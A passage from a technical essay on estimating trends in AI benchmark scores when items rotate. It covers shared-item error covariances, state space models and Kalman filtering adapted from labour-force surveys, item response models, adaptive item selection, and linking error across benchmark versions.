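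Such weights are risky if *r* is wrong. If an analyst assumes that *r* is 1 when it is really 0.5, the slope's standard error is 1.39, compared with 1.11 from ordinary least squares. When *r* is uncertain, keeping the ordinary least-squares line and correcting its standard error with the full covariance formula is safer. For *r* between 0.3 and 0.7, the corrected standard error is between 1.07 and 1.15, a narrow enough range to report.

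### What current benchmarks replace, and which models they rescore

The error in a trend also depends on whether maintainers test old models on the new items. If they do, every model on the leaderboard is scored on the same items, so the trend within a single version has the same error as it would if the benchmark didn't rotate items.

LiveBench is a benchmark of mathematics, coding, reasoning and language questions. *LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) reports that each monthly update replaces a sixth of the questions on average, mainly from the oldest and currently easiest tasks. *Position* (2026), a paper on the evidence behind claims of leading performance, still gives the one-sixth rule. In practice, the overlap can be uneven. The first update added 90 questions, bringing the total to 1,000, and the second replaced 132, all in mathematics. The overall score is an average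 of category scores, so a question's weight depends on its category. An exact covariance calculation therefore needs those weights as well as the number of shared questions.

White and colleagues re-run the evaluation on all models after each update, but they budget for at most 50 models and 200 questions a month, which suggests that models answer only the new questions and keep their old scores on the rest. An unchanged model's old scores include the same run noise, so *r* is 1 on the retained questions. If a sixth of the questions change and all questions count equally, the errors in that model's overall scores on two successive versions of the benchmark have a correlation of about 5/6. Seeing the same trend in next month's leaderboard therefore only weakly confirms it.

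Rescoring doesn't provide a long history, however, because the maintainers keep only the best or most popular 40 to 50 models and about two versions of each model family. An analyst who wants a trend over several years will need scores from older versions. If the analyst uses the score each model received when it first appeared, the series has rotating errors again. With a sixth of the items replaced for each new model and *r* = 0.5, the relative standard error over twelve models is 1.45, compared with 0.71 if all twelve had answered the same questions.

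*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) presents a collection of competitive programming problems, each labelled with its contest date. The collection keeps older problems when new ones are added, instead of replacing them at a fixed rate. The dates let evaluators score a new model only on problems published after the end date of its training data. *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, reports that version 6 has 1,055 problems from May 2023 to April 2025 and describes using a recent time window as common practice.

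The overlap therefore depends on which window the evaluator chooses. In Jain and colleagues' original collection, 511 problems dated from May 2023 or later, and 349 of those from September 2023 or later. If one model answers the full set and another only the later problems, the error correlation is *r* × √(349/511), or 0.41 when *r* is 0.5. If both answer only the 349 later problems, it is 0.5. The old problems remain available, so evaluators can rescore an earlier model on any window if they can still run it or have its saved answers. The Stanford lab's AIMS page for *LiveCodeBench* covers 1,055 items and 72 models and offers item-level responses, though some models have only an overall score. An analyst can use these responses to estimate *r* for pairs of models and recalculate their scores on a common window.

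*RSLiveBench-UAV* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on questions about drone photographs, and its rotation almost exactly matches the one in the moving-average result. It keeps a window of four scenes and replaces the oldest each month, so every scene stays for four versions. If the scenes were independent and counted equally, the errors would follow a moving average of order 3. The main experiments used 35,491 question records but only ten scenes. Questions about the same scene are likely to share its sampling error, so the number of questions can make the results look more precise than they are.

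Zhou and colleagues tested this rotation retrospectively by arranging the ten scenes into seven successive versions of four scenes each, with three scenes shared between neighbouring versions. The pattern of scores across models and tasks was more consistent between neighbouring versions than between single scenes, but the shared scenes make some of that consistency inevitable. Their comparison of sets with no scenes in common is a stronger test of whether the scores generalise. The average correlation between score patterns was 0.74 for single scenes and 0.92 for sets of four. These figures also reflect lasting differences between models and between tasks, so they are not estimates of *r*.

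Other benchmarks do not update old scores. *M-GATE* (2026) describes a multilingual benchmark that keeps each model's scores from the version current when the model was tested. A trend line through all of the benchmark's scores would combine results from different item subsets and judge panels. *OS-Omni* (2026) introduces a benchmark for computer-using agents. The benchmark releases 300 tasks at a time and compares only models tested on the same release. Each later release is meant to be harder, so joining the releases into one trend would introduce level breaks as well as sampling error.

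*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends reporting rolling-window results for current performance and adding a fixed suite when readers need a trend line. A permanent core within a rotating benchmark would serve a similar purpose. With half the items permanent and *r* = 0.5, the slope's relative standard error over five releases is 0.87, compared with 1.10 when each release replaces the oldest half. But the permanent items have longer to leak into training data, which could raise later scores and make the slope too steep.

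## The state space model and how it separates trend from error

A state space model treats every score as a noisy observation of capability, which can change by a different amount with each release. Fitting a straight line assumes that every release adds the same amount, so it can't show whether progress sped up or slowed down, although generalised least squares can give the line the right standard error.

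Survey statisticians developed these models for repeated population surveys, whose samples often partly overlap. Bell and Hillmer (1990), in *The time series approach to estimation for repeated surveys*, trace the approach to the recognition that survey results vary over time both because the population changes and because each sample differs from the population. They suggest that the approach could also suit other problems with both kinds of variation. Benchmark scores have both, but nobody appears to have published a model fitted to an AI benchmark series that includes an explicit covariance for shared items. The benchmark versions below are therefore adaptations, while the survey results come from real use.

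### True values that move over time

Classical survey theory treats each month's unemployment rate as a separate unknown constant. Earlier surveys then help to estimate this month's rate only if some of the same people took part in them. In 1973, Blight and Scott added a link between the rates themselves. Pfeffermann presents their model as two equations. With *x*ᵢₜ as the result on item *i* at release *t*, the benchmark version is

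*x*ᵢₜ − *μ*ₜ = *φ*(*x*ᵢ,ₜ₋₁ − *μ*ₜ₋₁) + *ε*ᵢₜ

*μ*ₜ − *c* = *λ*(*μ*ₜ₋₁ − *c*) + *η*ₜ

In the first equation, an item that was easier than average for one model tends to be easier than average for the next, and *φ* measures how strong this tendency is. In the second, the population average keeps a share *λ* of its distance from a long-run level *c*, then adds a new random change *η*ₜ. Blight and Scott found it somewhat anomalous that earlier theory linked each person's answers over time but not the averages of those answers.

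A year later, Scott and Smith showed that earlier surveys can improve the current estimate even when the samples have nobody in common. Populations usually change slowly, so last month's result says something about this month's value whoever answered the questions. For samples without overlap, their estimate is

estimate = (1 − *π*) × new result + *π* × prediction from earlier results

where *π* is the sampling variance of the new result divided by the total variance of the gap between the new result and its prediction. The prediction gets more weight when the new sample is small. The error variance is 1 − *π* times that of the new result alone. Scott and Smith worked with published averages because analysts often lack the individual answers, which is also the usual position of an outsider who studies benchmark scores.

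### Routine use at statistical agencies

*Estimation and Seasonal Adjustment of Population Means Using Data from Repeated Surveys* (Pfeffermann, 1991) extended the idea to rotating surveys with a trend, a seasonal pattern and correlated sampling errors. The state space model can use one overall average per round or a separate estimate for each group of respondents who joined the survey at the same time. In Israel's labour force survey, the separate estimates gave four observations of the same population value every quarter. Scoring each batch of benchmark items separately would likewise give several observations of the evaluated model's capability in each round.

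The US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses state space models to estimate employment and unemployment in every state. Its household survey covers about 72,000 households, but the median state has only 1,204. At an unemployment rate of 6%, the standard error is 0.11 percentage points for the whole country and 1.05 for the median state. The bureau introduced time series models for 39 states in 1989, added an explicit model of survey error in 1994 and extended it to all states in 1996 (Tiller, 2006, *Model-Based Labor Force estimates for Sub-National Areas with large Survey Errors*).

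Tiller reports that the variance of month-to-month change in the model estimates is, on average, about a third of the survey's, which makes the standard deviation a little over half as large. Some of this reduction comes from a second data source, such as unemployment insurance claims, and a benchmark may have no equivalent. A steadier series is also not necessarily more accurate, since a model can smooth out real changes along with the noise.

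Statistics Netherlands has used a state space model for its official monthly labour force figures since June 2010. Before that, it published a rolling three-month figure each month. *Dealing with small sample sizes, rotation group bias and discontinuities* (Van den Brakel and Krieg, 2015) explains that the rolling figures smoothed out monthly patterns and were less timely. Averaging neighbouring benchmark releases has a similar problem, because the average is less noisy but slower to show a real change.

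### Two equations for benchmark scores

The observation equation for a benchmark is

*y*ₜ = *μ*ₜ + *e*ₜ

where *y*ₜ is the score at release *t*, *μ*ₜ is the capability of the model tested and *e*ₜ combines item sampling error with run noise. The squared standard error of the score gives the variance of *e*ₜ, and the shared-item formula gives the covariance between the errors of two releases. No individual model changes here. The moving quantity is the capability of successive models.

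The transition equation describes how that capability moves. The simplest version is a random walk:

*μ*ₜ = *μ*ₜ₋₁ + *η*ₜ

Each change *η*ₜ has mean zero, so the best forecast of the next model's capability is the current model's capability. A random walk has no long-run level, whereas Blight and Scott's equation pulls the average back towards one, which would make little sense for a benchmark on which successive models keep improving. Analysts who normally expect improvement can add a constant gain *b* per release, called drift.

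In the moving-slope version, the expected gain can change as well:

*μ*ₜ = *μ*ₜ₋₁ + *β*ₜ₋₁ + *η*ₜ

*β*ₜ = *β*ₜ₋₁ + *ζ*ₜ

Here *β*ₜ is the current gain per release and *ζ*ₜ is a random change in that gain. Tiller explains that the trend is smooth if *η* varies little compared with *ζ*, and changes direction often if *ζ* varies little compared with *η*. Van den Brakel and Krieg (2009), in *Structural time series modelling of the monthly unemployment rate*, included both random terms. In their 2015 paper, they tested whether the model needed *η* and found no evidence that it did (*p* = 0.75), so they left it out.

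The choice of trend model matters most for forecasts. A random walk without drift extends the last estimate as a flat line, and drift gives the line a fixed slope. The moving-slope version extends the most recent slope, so it projects a recent acceleration into the future even if the acceleration wasn't real. Its forecast variance eventually grows roughly as the cube of the forecast distance, while a random walk's variance grows linearly.

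Survey models often include an irregular term for real but temporary departures from the trend. In a benchmark series, such a departure could come from a small, cheap model released between two large ones. A forecaster would want to exclude it, but a buyer considering that model would want to include it. Van den Brakel and Krieg can separate the irregular term from sampling error because they calculate the error's variance and correlations directly from the survey data. Item results allow the same separation for benchmarks.

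### Uneven release dates and bounded scores

AI models are released at irregular intervals, unlike labour force surveys, which arrive every month. In a random walk, the variance of the change should therefore grow in proportion to the time between releases. If changes over six months have a standard deviation of 4 points, the standard deviation is 2.8 points over three months and 5.7 points over a year. In the moving-slope version, suppose that *η* is absent and the slope gains a variance of *q* per month. After *d* months without a score, the random changes in slope have added *qd* to the variance of the slope and *qd*³/3 to the variance of the level, and the covariance between the two additions is *qd*²/2.

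This rule implies that two models released on the same day are equally capable. Adding an irregular term for each model solves this problem by letting models differ in capability even when they share a release date.

Scores also can't go below 0% or above 100%, but a random walk can. The analyst can avoid this by modelling the logit of capability, which has no upper or lower limit. An increase of 0.5 on the logit scale takes a model from 50% to 62%, or from 90% to 94%. To convert a standard error, the analyst divides it by *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the score as a proportion. With 200 items and one attempt at each, the standard error is 3.5 points at 50% and 2.1 points at 90%. On the logit scale these become 0.14 and 0.24, so a score near the ceiling contains less information about progress. The conversion leaves the error correlations about the same.

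The approximation gets worse for scores near 0% or 100%, and scores at exactly those values have no finite logit. Modeling the number of correct answers directly works better in these cases, although the ordinary Kalman filter then no longer gives exact results.

### Predict, compare, weight and update

The Kalman filter estimates the unseen capability one release at a time. Suppose one model scores 50% and its successor scores 58%. Each score has a standard error of 3.5 points, and the true changes between releases have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 4 points. The analyst knows nothing about the starting level before seeing the first score, and the two tests share no items.

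After the first score, the estimate is 50 and its variance is 3.5² = 12.25. The filter then goes through four steps:

1. Predict. The expected change is zero, so the prediction for the second model is also 50. Its variance rises to 12.25 + 4² = 28.25, because capability may have changed.
2. Compare. The second score is 8 points above the prediction. This gap is the one-step prediction error. Its variance is 28.25 + 12.25 = 40.5, so its standard deviation is 6.4 points and a gap of 8 is not surprising.
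3. Weight. The weight on the gap, known as the Kalman gain, is 28.25 / 40.5 = 0.70.
4. Update. The new estimate is 50 + 0.70 × 8 = 55.6. Its variance is 28.25 × (1 − 0.70), or about 8.5, which gives a standard error of 2.9 points.

Scott and Smith's formula gives the same result, with *π* = 12.25 / 40.5 = 0.30. The estimate's standard error is smaller than the 3.5 points of the second score alone, although the tests had no items in common. When a third model appears, the filter starts from the estimate of 55.6 and its variance of 8.5, and does not need the earlier scores.

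The second score also contains information about the first model. If large changes are unlikely, a score of 58 suggests that the earlier 50 was somewhat low by chance. Smoothing corrects for this by working backwards through the series. Here it moves the first estimate by 12.25 / 28.25 = 0.43 of the revision to the second estimate, from 50 to 52.4. The estimated true rise is therefore 55.6 − 52.4 = 3.2 points. An analyst who subtracted the original filter estimates would get 5.6 points, because the first of those estimates does not use the second score.

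Tiller notes that smoothed estimates never have a larger variance than filtered ones, and that the improvement is usually greatest towards the middle of a series. But smoothed estimates use later data that forecasters didn't have at the time, so a fair test of past forecasts has to use the filtered estimates. The US bureau smooths its state figures only once a year because monthly revisions would probably confuse users.

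The estimate of 3.2 points for an observed gain of 8 reflects the assumption that true changes average zero. If past releases had gained 5 points on average, with the same standard deviation of 4, the model would pull the estimate towards 5 instead, giving 6.2 points. The expected gain can matter more than the exact treatment of the overlap, so an analyst should state it and explain where it came from.

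### Putting the shared items into the filter

The ordinary Kalman filter assumes that the errors in different scores are independent. There are two ways to handle errors that are not.

One is to carry the errors in the state, the list of unseen quantities that the filter tracks. Suppose the maintainers replace a third of the items at each release, and let *u*ₜ be the luck of the batch that entered at release *t*. The observation equation becomes

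*y*ₜ = *μ*ₜ + (*u*ₜ + *u*ₜ₋₁ + *u*ₜ₋₂) / 3 + run noise

The state now contains capability and the luck of the three current batches. At each release, a new batch enters and the oldest leaves. Only run noise remains outside the state, and it is independent between models, so the ordinary filter works again. This version assumes that a batch is equally easy or hard for successive models.

Tiller's model for the US states uses the same approach. Households take part for four months, leave for eight and return for four, so the samples share 75%, 50% and 25% of their households at gaps of one, two and three months. They share none at gaps of four to eight months, but the overlap reaches 50% again after a year. A moving-average term accounts for this overlap. Another term accounts for the correlation between samples with no households in common, which arises because new households come from the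 same census blocks as those they replace.

The drawback is the size of the state. Pfeffermann and Tiller (2006), in *Small-area estimation with state-space models subject to benchmark constraints*, describe a state with 30 elements for each US state, half of them for sampling errors. A joint model of 12 states would have 360. They therefore developed a filter that takes the error covariances directly and does not track the errors themselves. At each release it treats the prediction and the new score as two measurements of the same capability, whose errors may be correlated. When each release has a single score, the weight on the one-step prediction error is

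weight = (*P* − *C*) / (*P* + *s*² − 2*C*)

where *P* is the variance of the prediction, *s*² is the error variance of the new score and *C* is the covariance between the prediction's error and the new score's error. To find *C* for a random walk, the analyst multiplies each earlier score's weight in the prediction by its shared-item covariance with the new score, then adds the results. If *C* is zero, the formula gives the ordinary Kalman gain.

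Suppose that the two tests in the example have 200 items each and share 150, with an item-level correlation of 0.5. The error correlation is then 0.375, and *C* is 0.375 × 12.25 = 4.6. The weight rises from 0.70 to 0.76, and the estimate for the second model rises from 55.6 to 56.0. Smoothing also revises the first model's score by less. For the change between two releases, filtering and smoothing together reduce to a single formula:

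estimated rise = observed rise × 4² / [4² + 2 × 3.5² × (1 − error correlation)]

| Items shared | Error correlation | Noise in the observed rise (SD) | Estimated true rise | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4.9 | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| 150 of 200 | 0.375 | 3.9 | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| All 200 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 2.6 |

Item overlap strengthens the evidence for progress, but even when all items are shared, the 95% interval for the true rise includes zero.

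Pfeffermann and Tiller's filter loses a little precision because it keeps the old prediction as a single number and cannot reweight the scores that went into it. They illustrate this with three measurements of one constant, whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 between neighbours and 0.25 between the first and third. The best weights are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. The filter has already given the first two measurements equal weight, so its weights are 0.31, 0.31 and 0.38. Its standard error is less than 1% larger than the minimum possible. In the unemployment data for the nine US census divisions, Pfeffermann and Tiller found an average loss of at most 3%.

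Most benchmark series are short enough to avoid this compromise. With a few dozen releases, the analyst can put all the scores in one vector *y* and calculate every smoothed estimate at once:

estimates = *a* + *M*(*M* + *V*)⁻¹(*y* − *a*)

The vector *a* holds the capabilities expected before seeing the scores, and *M* holds their variances and covariances under the transition equation. *V* is the error covariance matrix from generalised least squares. Giving the starting level a very large variance assumes almost nothing about its value. This calculation gives the same estimates as an exact filter followed by smoothing, and it can handle any pattern of overlap, including one that changes from release to release.

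Whichever method the analyst uses, they should estimate the error correlations from the items rather than from the shape of the score series. Tiller estimates the survey error from information about the sample design, then holds it fixed while fitting the trend, because a correlated error can look much like a changing population value. Estimating the correlations inside a state space model can go wrong even in favourable conditions. *A model to exploit surveys constructed with rotating panels*, a software tutorial, simulates survey errors with known correlations and gives those errors directly to the model, which still underestimates the correlations.

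### Why ignoring the overlap can shrink a gain or exaggerate a trend

With only two releases, a filter that ignores the overlap and treats the errors as independent shrinks the estimated gain too much, because part of the error cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. In the example, it estimates a gain of 3.2 points from the 8-point rise instead of 4.1.

In a long rotating series, the filter already has an estimate of the level from releases with mostly different items. If an easy new batch then raises several scores in a row, the filter treats the increase as real progress, because independent errors would rarely produce such a run.

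Suppose each release has 200 items and replaces a sixth of them, scores have a standard error of 3.5 points, and true changes have a standard deviation of 1 point. If the filter does not model the overlap, its weight on each one-step prediction error settles at about 0.25. A new batch of 33 items that is 6 points easier than average raises the next six scores by 1 point each. Batches this easy are common, since 6 points is about one standard deviation in Wang's difficulty model. The filter's estimate rises by 0.25 points after the first of these scores and is 0.8 points too high by the sixth, although capability has not changed.

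With an item-level correlation of 0.5, this filter would report a standard error of 1.7 points when the true figure is 2.3. Reducing the weight to about 0.19 would be best for a filter of this form, but it would barely lower the true standard error, so the understated error is the larger problem. If true changes have a standard deviation of 4 points instead of 1, the filter relies more on the latest score and reports a standard error of 2.9 points when the true figure is 3.2.

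These figures assume that the analyst knows how much capability varies. Usually the analyst has to estimate this from the same scores, and persistent errors can make the estimate too high. The filter then gives new scores even more weight. Tiller describes a related fault in standard seasonal adjustment methods, which ignore survey error and let much of it into the trend.

### When capability jumps

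A filter that assumes small changes adjusts slowly to a large one. The US entered a recession in March 2001, and the September 11 attacks followed. Pfeffermann and Tiller compared the national survey estimate of unemployment with the sum of the model estimates for the nine census divisions. For about a year from March, the model total was below the survey estimate, in some months by more than two of the survey's standard errors. A benchmark model would probably understate progress in the same way if a new training method caused a sudden jump in capability.

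If analysts have outside evidence of a jump, they can increase the variance in the transition equation for that period. According to Pfeffermann, *Estimating monthly Labour Force Figures during the COVID-19 pandemic in the Netherlands* (Van den Brakel, Souren and Krieg, 2021) did this by allowing the slope to vary more during the pandemic, which gave the latest survey results more weight and past results less.

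Pfeffermann and Tiller's solution is to make the model estimates for small areas add up to a reliable survey figure for a larger one. In 2001, this constraint raised the estimates for the census divisions by 2% to 4% on average. In the other years from 1998 to 2003, its average effect was no more than about 1%, so it did little when the model was already working well. A benchmark analyst could similarly fit separate trends for mathematics, coding and language, then require their average to match the overall score, which is based on more items. But if one category moves differently from the rest, the constraint can make that category's estimate worse. This happened in New England in 2001, where the model estimates were already above the survey figures and the constraint raised them further.

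### A procedure for a benchmark series

An analyst could apply the method as follows:

1. For each score, record the model's release date, the number of items, the number of attempts per item and the number of items shared with every other release. Mark any change in the scoring method, because the overlap covariance cannot correct for a level break.
2. Calculate the standard error of every score and the covariance of every pair. Without item results, repeat the analysis for item-level correlations of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7.
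3. Convert scores, standard errors and covariances to the logit scale if the series comes close to 0% or 100%.
4. Start with a random walk with drift, and let its variance grow with the time between releases. Add a moving slope only if the series is long enough to show that the rate of progress has changed.
5. Hold the error covariances fixed and estimate the remaining unknowns by maximum likelihood. If *v*ₜ is the one-step prediction error and *F*ₜ is its variance, this means choosing the values that make the sum of log *F*ₜ + *v*ₜ² / *F*ₜ as small as possible. A short series may leave the variance of true changes very uncertain, so try several plausible values as well.
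6. Run the exact filter, with the shared errors in its state. Smooth the results to describe past progress, but use the filtered estimates to judge how well the model would have forecast each new score.
7. Divide each one-step prediction error by its standard deviation, √*F*ₜ. If the model is right, the results should look like independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

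The pattern of these standardised errors can help locate a fault. If most are positive, the assumed drift is probably too low. Long runs with the same sign suggest the rate of progress has changed or the errors are more strongly correlated than the analyst assumed. If the errors are often above 2 or below −2, the model understates the variance of the scores or of the true changes. But a series of twelve releases gives at most eleven errors, and their average would have to be above 0.6 or below −0.6 to be distinguishable from chance.

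## Modelling each item instead of the average score

The state space models so far use only the average score for each release and the number of items that releases share. An analyst who also has the item results can estimate a single difficulty for each item that applies to every AI model that attempted it. If a release replaces easy items with hard ones, the analyst can attribute the drop in scores to the items rather than the AI models.

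### One- and two-parameter models

Item response models come from educational testing, where students often sit different versions of an exam. In the one-parameter version, also known as the Rasch model, the chance that model *s* solves item *i* is

*P*ᵢₛ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*θ*ₛ − *b*ᵢ)))

where *θ*ₛ is the model's ability and *b*ᵢ is the item's difficulty, both in logits. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of success. One logit more ability raises the chance to 73%, and two logits raise it to 88%. For a given item population, the capability *μ* is the average of these chances over all the difficulties in the population. It always rises with *θ*, so *θ* is a transformation of capability.

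The two-parameter version adds a discrimination *a*ᵢ for each item:

*P*ᵢₛ = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*ᵢ(*θ*ₛ − *b*ᵢ)))

A high discrimination means the chance of success rises steeply with ability around the item's difficulty. A model whose ability is one logit above the difficulty has an 88% chance of success if *a* is 2, but only 62% if *a* is 0.5. A very low discrimination can indicate a faulty item. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, fitted this version to the results of 102 language models on six benchmarks and found that many low-discrimination items had wrong answer keys.

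Both versions assume that, once the models' abilities and the items' difficulties are known, a model's results on different items are independent, and so are two models' results on the same item. The second assumption is doubtful for successive models from one developer, since Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company were especially likely to choose the same wrong answers.

### Averaging over difficulties gives back the covariance

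A linear version shows how item models relate to the shared-item covariance. Suppose that the mark of model *s* on item *i* is

*x*ᵢₛ = *μ*ₛ + *d*ᵢ + *ε*ᵢₛ

where *d*ᵢ is how much easier the item is than average. Across the item population, *d* has mean zero and variance *τ*². The term *ε*ᵢₛ contains run noise and anything about the item that affects only this model. A release's score is then *μ*ₛ plus the average *d* of its items plus the average *ε*. If releases *s* and *t* have *m* items in common, the same *m* values of *d* appear in both averages, so

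Cov(scoreₛ, scoreₜ) = *m* *τ*² / (*n*ₛ *n*ₜ)

This is the shared-item formula with *g* = *τ*². The covariance method averages over the unknown difficulties, while the item model estimates them. Both account for the same error, so an analyst who has already adjusted the scores for item difficulty should not also apply the original overlap covariance.

The logistic models have no formula this simple, but *g* is still the covariance between two models' chances of success across the population of items. An item model therefore predicts how the item-level correlation *r* changes as the gap between two models' accuracies grows. For example, suppose a normal curve replaces the logistic one and item difficulties vary enough to give *r* = 0.5 for two models that both score 50%. The same difficulties give *r* = 0.24 for one model that scores 20% and another that scores 80%.

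### When the replacements are harder

The covariance method assumes that new and retired items come from the same population. If the new items are harder, the estimated gain is biased, and the standard error does not account for that bias.

In the earlier example, two releases had 200 items each and shared 150. Suppose now that the 50 new items are 12 points harder than the 50 retired ones. The table compares four ways of estimating the gain, using the linear version and the same *r* of 0.5:

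| Estimate of the gain | Standard error | Bias from the harder items |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the two scores | 3.9 points | −3.0 points |
| Shared items only | 4.0 points | None |
| All item results, assuming one item population | 3.7 points | −1.7 points |
| All item results, with every difficulty known | 3.5 points | None |

When only these two models have been tested, an item model that leaves every difficulty free gives the second result. Each new or retired item has results from only one of them, so we cannot use those items to tell whether a change in marks came from the model or from the items. Assuming that all the difficulties come from one population lets the comparison use those items again, but it also reintroduces some of the bias.

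Results from other models can solve this problem if enough of those models answered both the old and the new items, because their scores then show how much harder the new items are. If every item's difficulty is known, the standard error falls to 3.5 points, the same as if the two releases had shared all 200 items. Maintainers can therefore get some of the benefit of a larger overlap by testing older models on the new items.

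This doesn't require a huge number of models. Stanford's page for *LiveCodeBench* lists 72. With results from that many, the standard error for one item's difficulty is at least 0.24 logits, or about 6 percentage points near a 50% success rate. The standard error for the average difficulty of 50 new items could be below 1 point if the errors are independent.

The main drawback of item models is that they require item-level results. They also restrict how the tested models can differ. In the one-parameter version, items must have the same order of difficulty for every model. The two-parameter version lets the order change with ability. Suppose two items both have a difficulty of 0, but one has a discrimination of 2 and the other 0.5. A model with an ability of −2 solves the first 2% of the time and the second 27% of the time. A model with an ability of 2 solves them 98% and 73% of the time.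 But two models with the same ability must still have the same chance of solving each item, even if one specialises in code and the other in images.

Hofmann and colleagues found that this restriction matters in practice. In their tests, estimating a separate ability for each of the six benchmarks worked better than estimating a single ability across all of them.

### Choosing different items for each model

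Once the difficulties are known, an evaluator can choose items to suit the model being tested. The Fisher information of an item measures how much its result narrows down the model's ability. In the two-parameter model it is

*a*² *P*(1 − *P*)

An item gives the most information about a model's ability when the model has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. Hofmann and colleagues estimate the model's ability after each answer, then choose the remaining item with the most information, so stronger models receive harder items.

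The tests used saved checkpoints from the training of six language models. On MMLU, the method gave steadier training curves than randomly chosen items did, with fifty times fewer items, and its results better predicted a model's rank on another benchmark of the same capability. With ten items per benchmark, its average error in predicted rank was 10.1 places, compared with 20.0 for an earlier method of choosing items. A measure of how much scores jumped between checkpoints fell from 28.3 to 10.7.

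Raw scores from such a test are useless for tracking progress, because every model receives items it has a roughly even chance of solving. The overlap covariance doesn't apply either, since it is valid only when the choice of items is unrelated to how the models perform. Comparisons depend entirely on the estimated item difficulties, which Hofmann and colleagues keep fixed when they test a new model. An error in the estimate for a frequently chosen item would therefore affect many results.

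### Abilities that move over time

A dynamic item response model combines item difficulties with a transition equation. In the usual version, ability follows a random walk, as in the state space model. The initial ability has variance *C*, and each random change has variance *σ*². The item results replace the average score in the observation equation.

Chen, Montgomery and Garnett (2025), in *A Dynamic, Ordinal Gaussian Process Item Response Theoretic Model*, point out a weakness of the random walk. The prior variance of ability grows with every step. If *C* is 1 and *σ*² is 0.25, the prior standard deviation doubles from 1 to 2 after twelve steps. The Martin–Quinn scores, which estimate the ideology of US Supreme Court justices with this method, can therefore give justices extreme positions near the end of their careers.

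Ability estimates become less reliable when a benchmark is too easy. If the latest AI model solves all 200 items, the results rule out a low ability but set almost no upper limit. The estimate then depends heavily on the transition equation, and a random walk with a large variance allows very high values.

One remedy is to multiply the previous ability by √(1 − *σ*²/*C*) before adding the new change, which keeps the variance at *C*. Chen and colleagues object that this discounts earlier observations. They instead use a Gaussian process, which treats abilities at all times as jointly normal, with a higher correlation between abilities at nearby times. Ability has the same prior mean and variance at every time point.

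Both remedies pull abilities towards a fixed average, which is reasonable for judges or public opinion but not for AI models that keep improving. An analyst could include a rising trend and apply the constant-variance process only to departures from that trend. The assumed trend would then strongly influence the estimate for any model that solves nearly every item.

### Fixing the scale

Item results determine only the differences between abilities and difficulties, because adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty leaves every *P* unchanged. In the two-parameter model, doubling all the abilities and difficulties and halving the discriminations also leaves every *P* unchanged. The analyst therefore has to choose an origin and a unit, for example by setting the mean of the abilities to 0 and their standard deviation to 1.

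If the analyst fits each release separately, setting the average ability to 0 each time would hide any general progress. Anchor items, which stay the same between releases, connect the scales. Suppose that in the one-parameter model the anchor items have an average difficulty of 0.3 on the old scale and −0.5 on the new one. The items have not changed, so the new scale's zero corresponds to 0.8 on the old scale. If the average ability was set to 0 both times, the second group of models is 0.8 logits more able on average.

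Maintainers of large item banks face the same task at every update. In *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks*, Jewsbury, Nydick and colleagues (2026) developed a method for the Duolingo English Test, whose bank contains tens of thousands of items each quarter. Refitting all past answers whenever the bank changes takes a lot of computation, so they fit each quarter separately and use the anchor items to put the results on one scale. Before linking the quarters, they remove the 10% of anchor items that agree least with the others.

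The link between two quarters is uncertain. A Bayesian fit produces many sets of plausible parameter values, and Jewsbury and colleagues calculate a separate link for each set so that the final estimates include this uncertainty. Over four quarters, the difficulties had a correlation of 0.998 with those from a single fit to all the data, and their estimated uncertainties had a correlation of 0.970.

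Nobody has shown that the method works as well for AI benchmarks. It assumes that different people take the test in each quarter. LiveBench and similar benchmarks re-evaluate the same models after an update, so combining the versions as if they were independent would count some of the evidence twice.

### Anchor items bring their own error

A link is exact only if every anchor item keeps the same difficulty relative to the other anchors. In practice, some become easier or harder. For example, a topic may enter the school curriculum, or old benchmark items may become familiar to models. A different choice of anchors would then give a different trend. Researchers in educational testing call the uncertainty from this choice "linking error".

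Robitzsch (2023), in *Linking Error in the 2PL Model*, gives the basic result for the one-parameter model:

linking error = *τ*_b / √*I*

where *I* is the number of anchor items and *τ*_b is the standard deviation of the changes in their difficulty. Testing more students does not reduce this error. Robitzsch's simulations use 10 to 80 items and values of 0.25 and 0.5 for *τ*_b. The formula then gives a linking error between about 0.03 and 0.16 standard deviations of student ability. On a scale like that of PISA, the international test of 15-year-olds, where a standard deviation is about 100 points, this would be 3 to 16 points. These sizes follow from the simulation settings and are not measurements from PISA.

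For trends in one country's average, Robitzsch separates three ways in which an item's difficulty can differ from its general level. With *n*₁ and *n*₂ items in the two tests and *m* in both, the squared linking error is

*τ*_c² [1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂ − 2*m*/(*n*₁*n*₂)] + 2*τ*_d²/*m* + *τ*_cd² [1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂]

Here *τ*_c measures lasting differences between countries, such as those that arise when one country teaches an item's subject unusually well. *τ*_d measures changes over time that affect all countries, and *τ*_cd measures changes specific to one country.

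The *τ*_c part has the same form as the shared-item covariance. A country's lasting advantage on an item cancels if the item is in both tests, but adds error if the item is in only one. The same could happen with a developer whose successive models are all unusually good at certain items. Fitting an item model removes the error caused by general item difficulties but not the error caused by these lasting advantages, so some overlap covariance can remain.

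Changes that affect all countries don't cancel in this way. They make the anchors unreliable, and the error depends only on *m*. If the maintainers replace most items at once, the new benchmark may be large, but only a few anchors will connect it to the old one.

This error may be small for a single update. On a benchmark's logit scale, a *τ*_b of 0.25 and 150 anchors give a linking error of 0.02 logits, or about 0.5 points near a score of 50%. Over a long series of rotating items, the first and last releases have no items in common, so the analyst has to link them through every release in between. If the changes at different steps are independent, the squared errors add up, and after eleven links the error would be 1.7 points, or 3.4 with a *τ*_b of 0.5.

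Items that share a text or a problem template can also change difficulty together. For groups of equal size, Robitzsch's results give a squared linking error of *τ*_group²/*H* + *τ*_item²/*I*, where *H* is the number of groups. Adding more variants of the same templates reduces only the item term, as Qiu found for scores.

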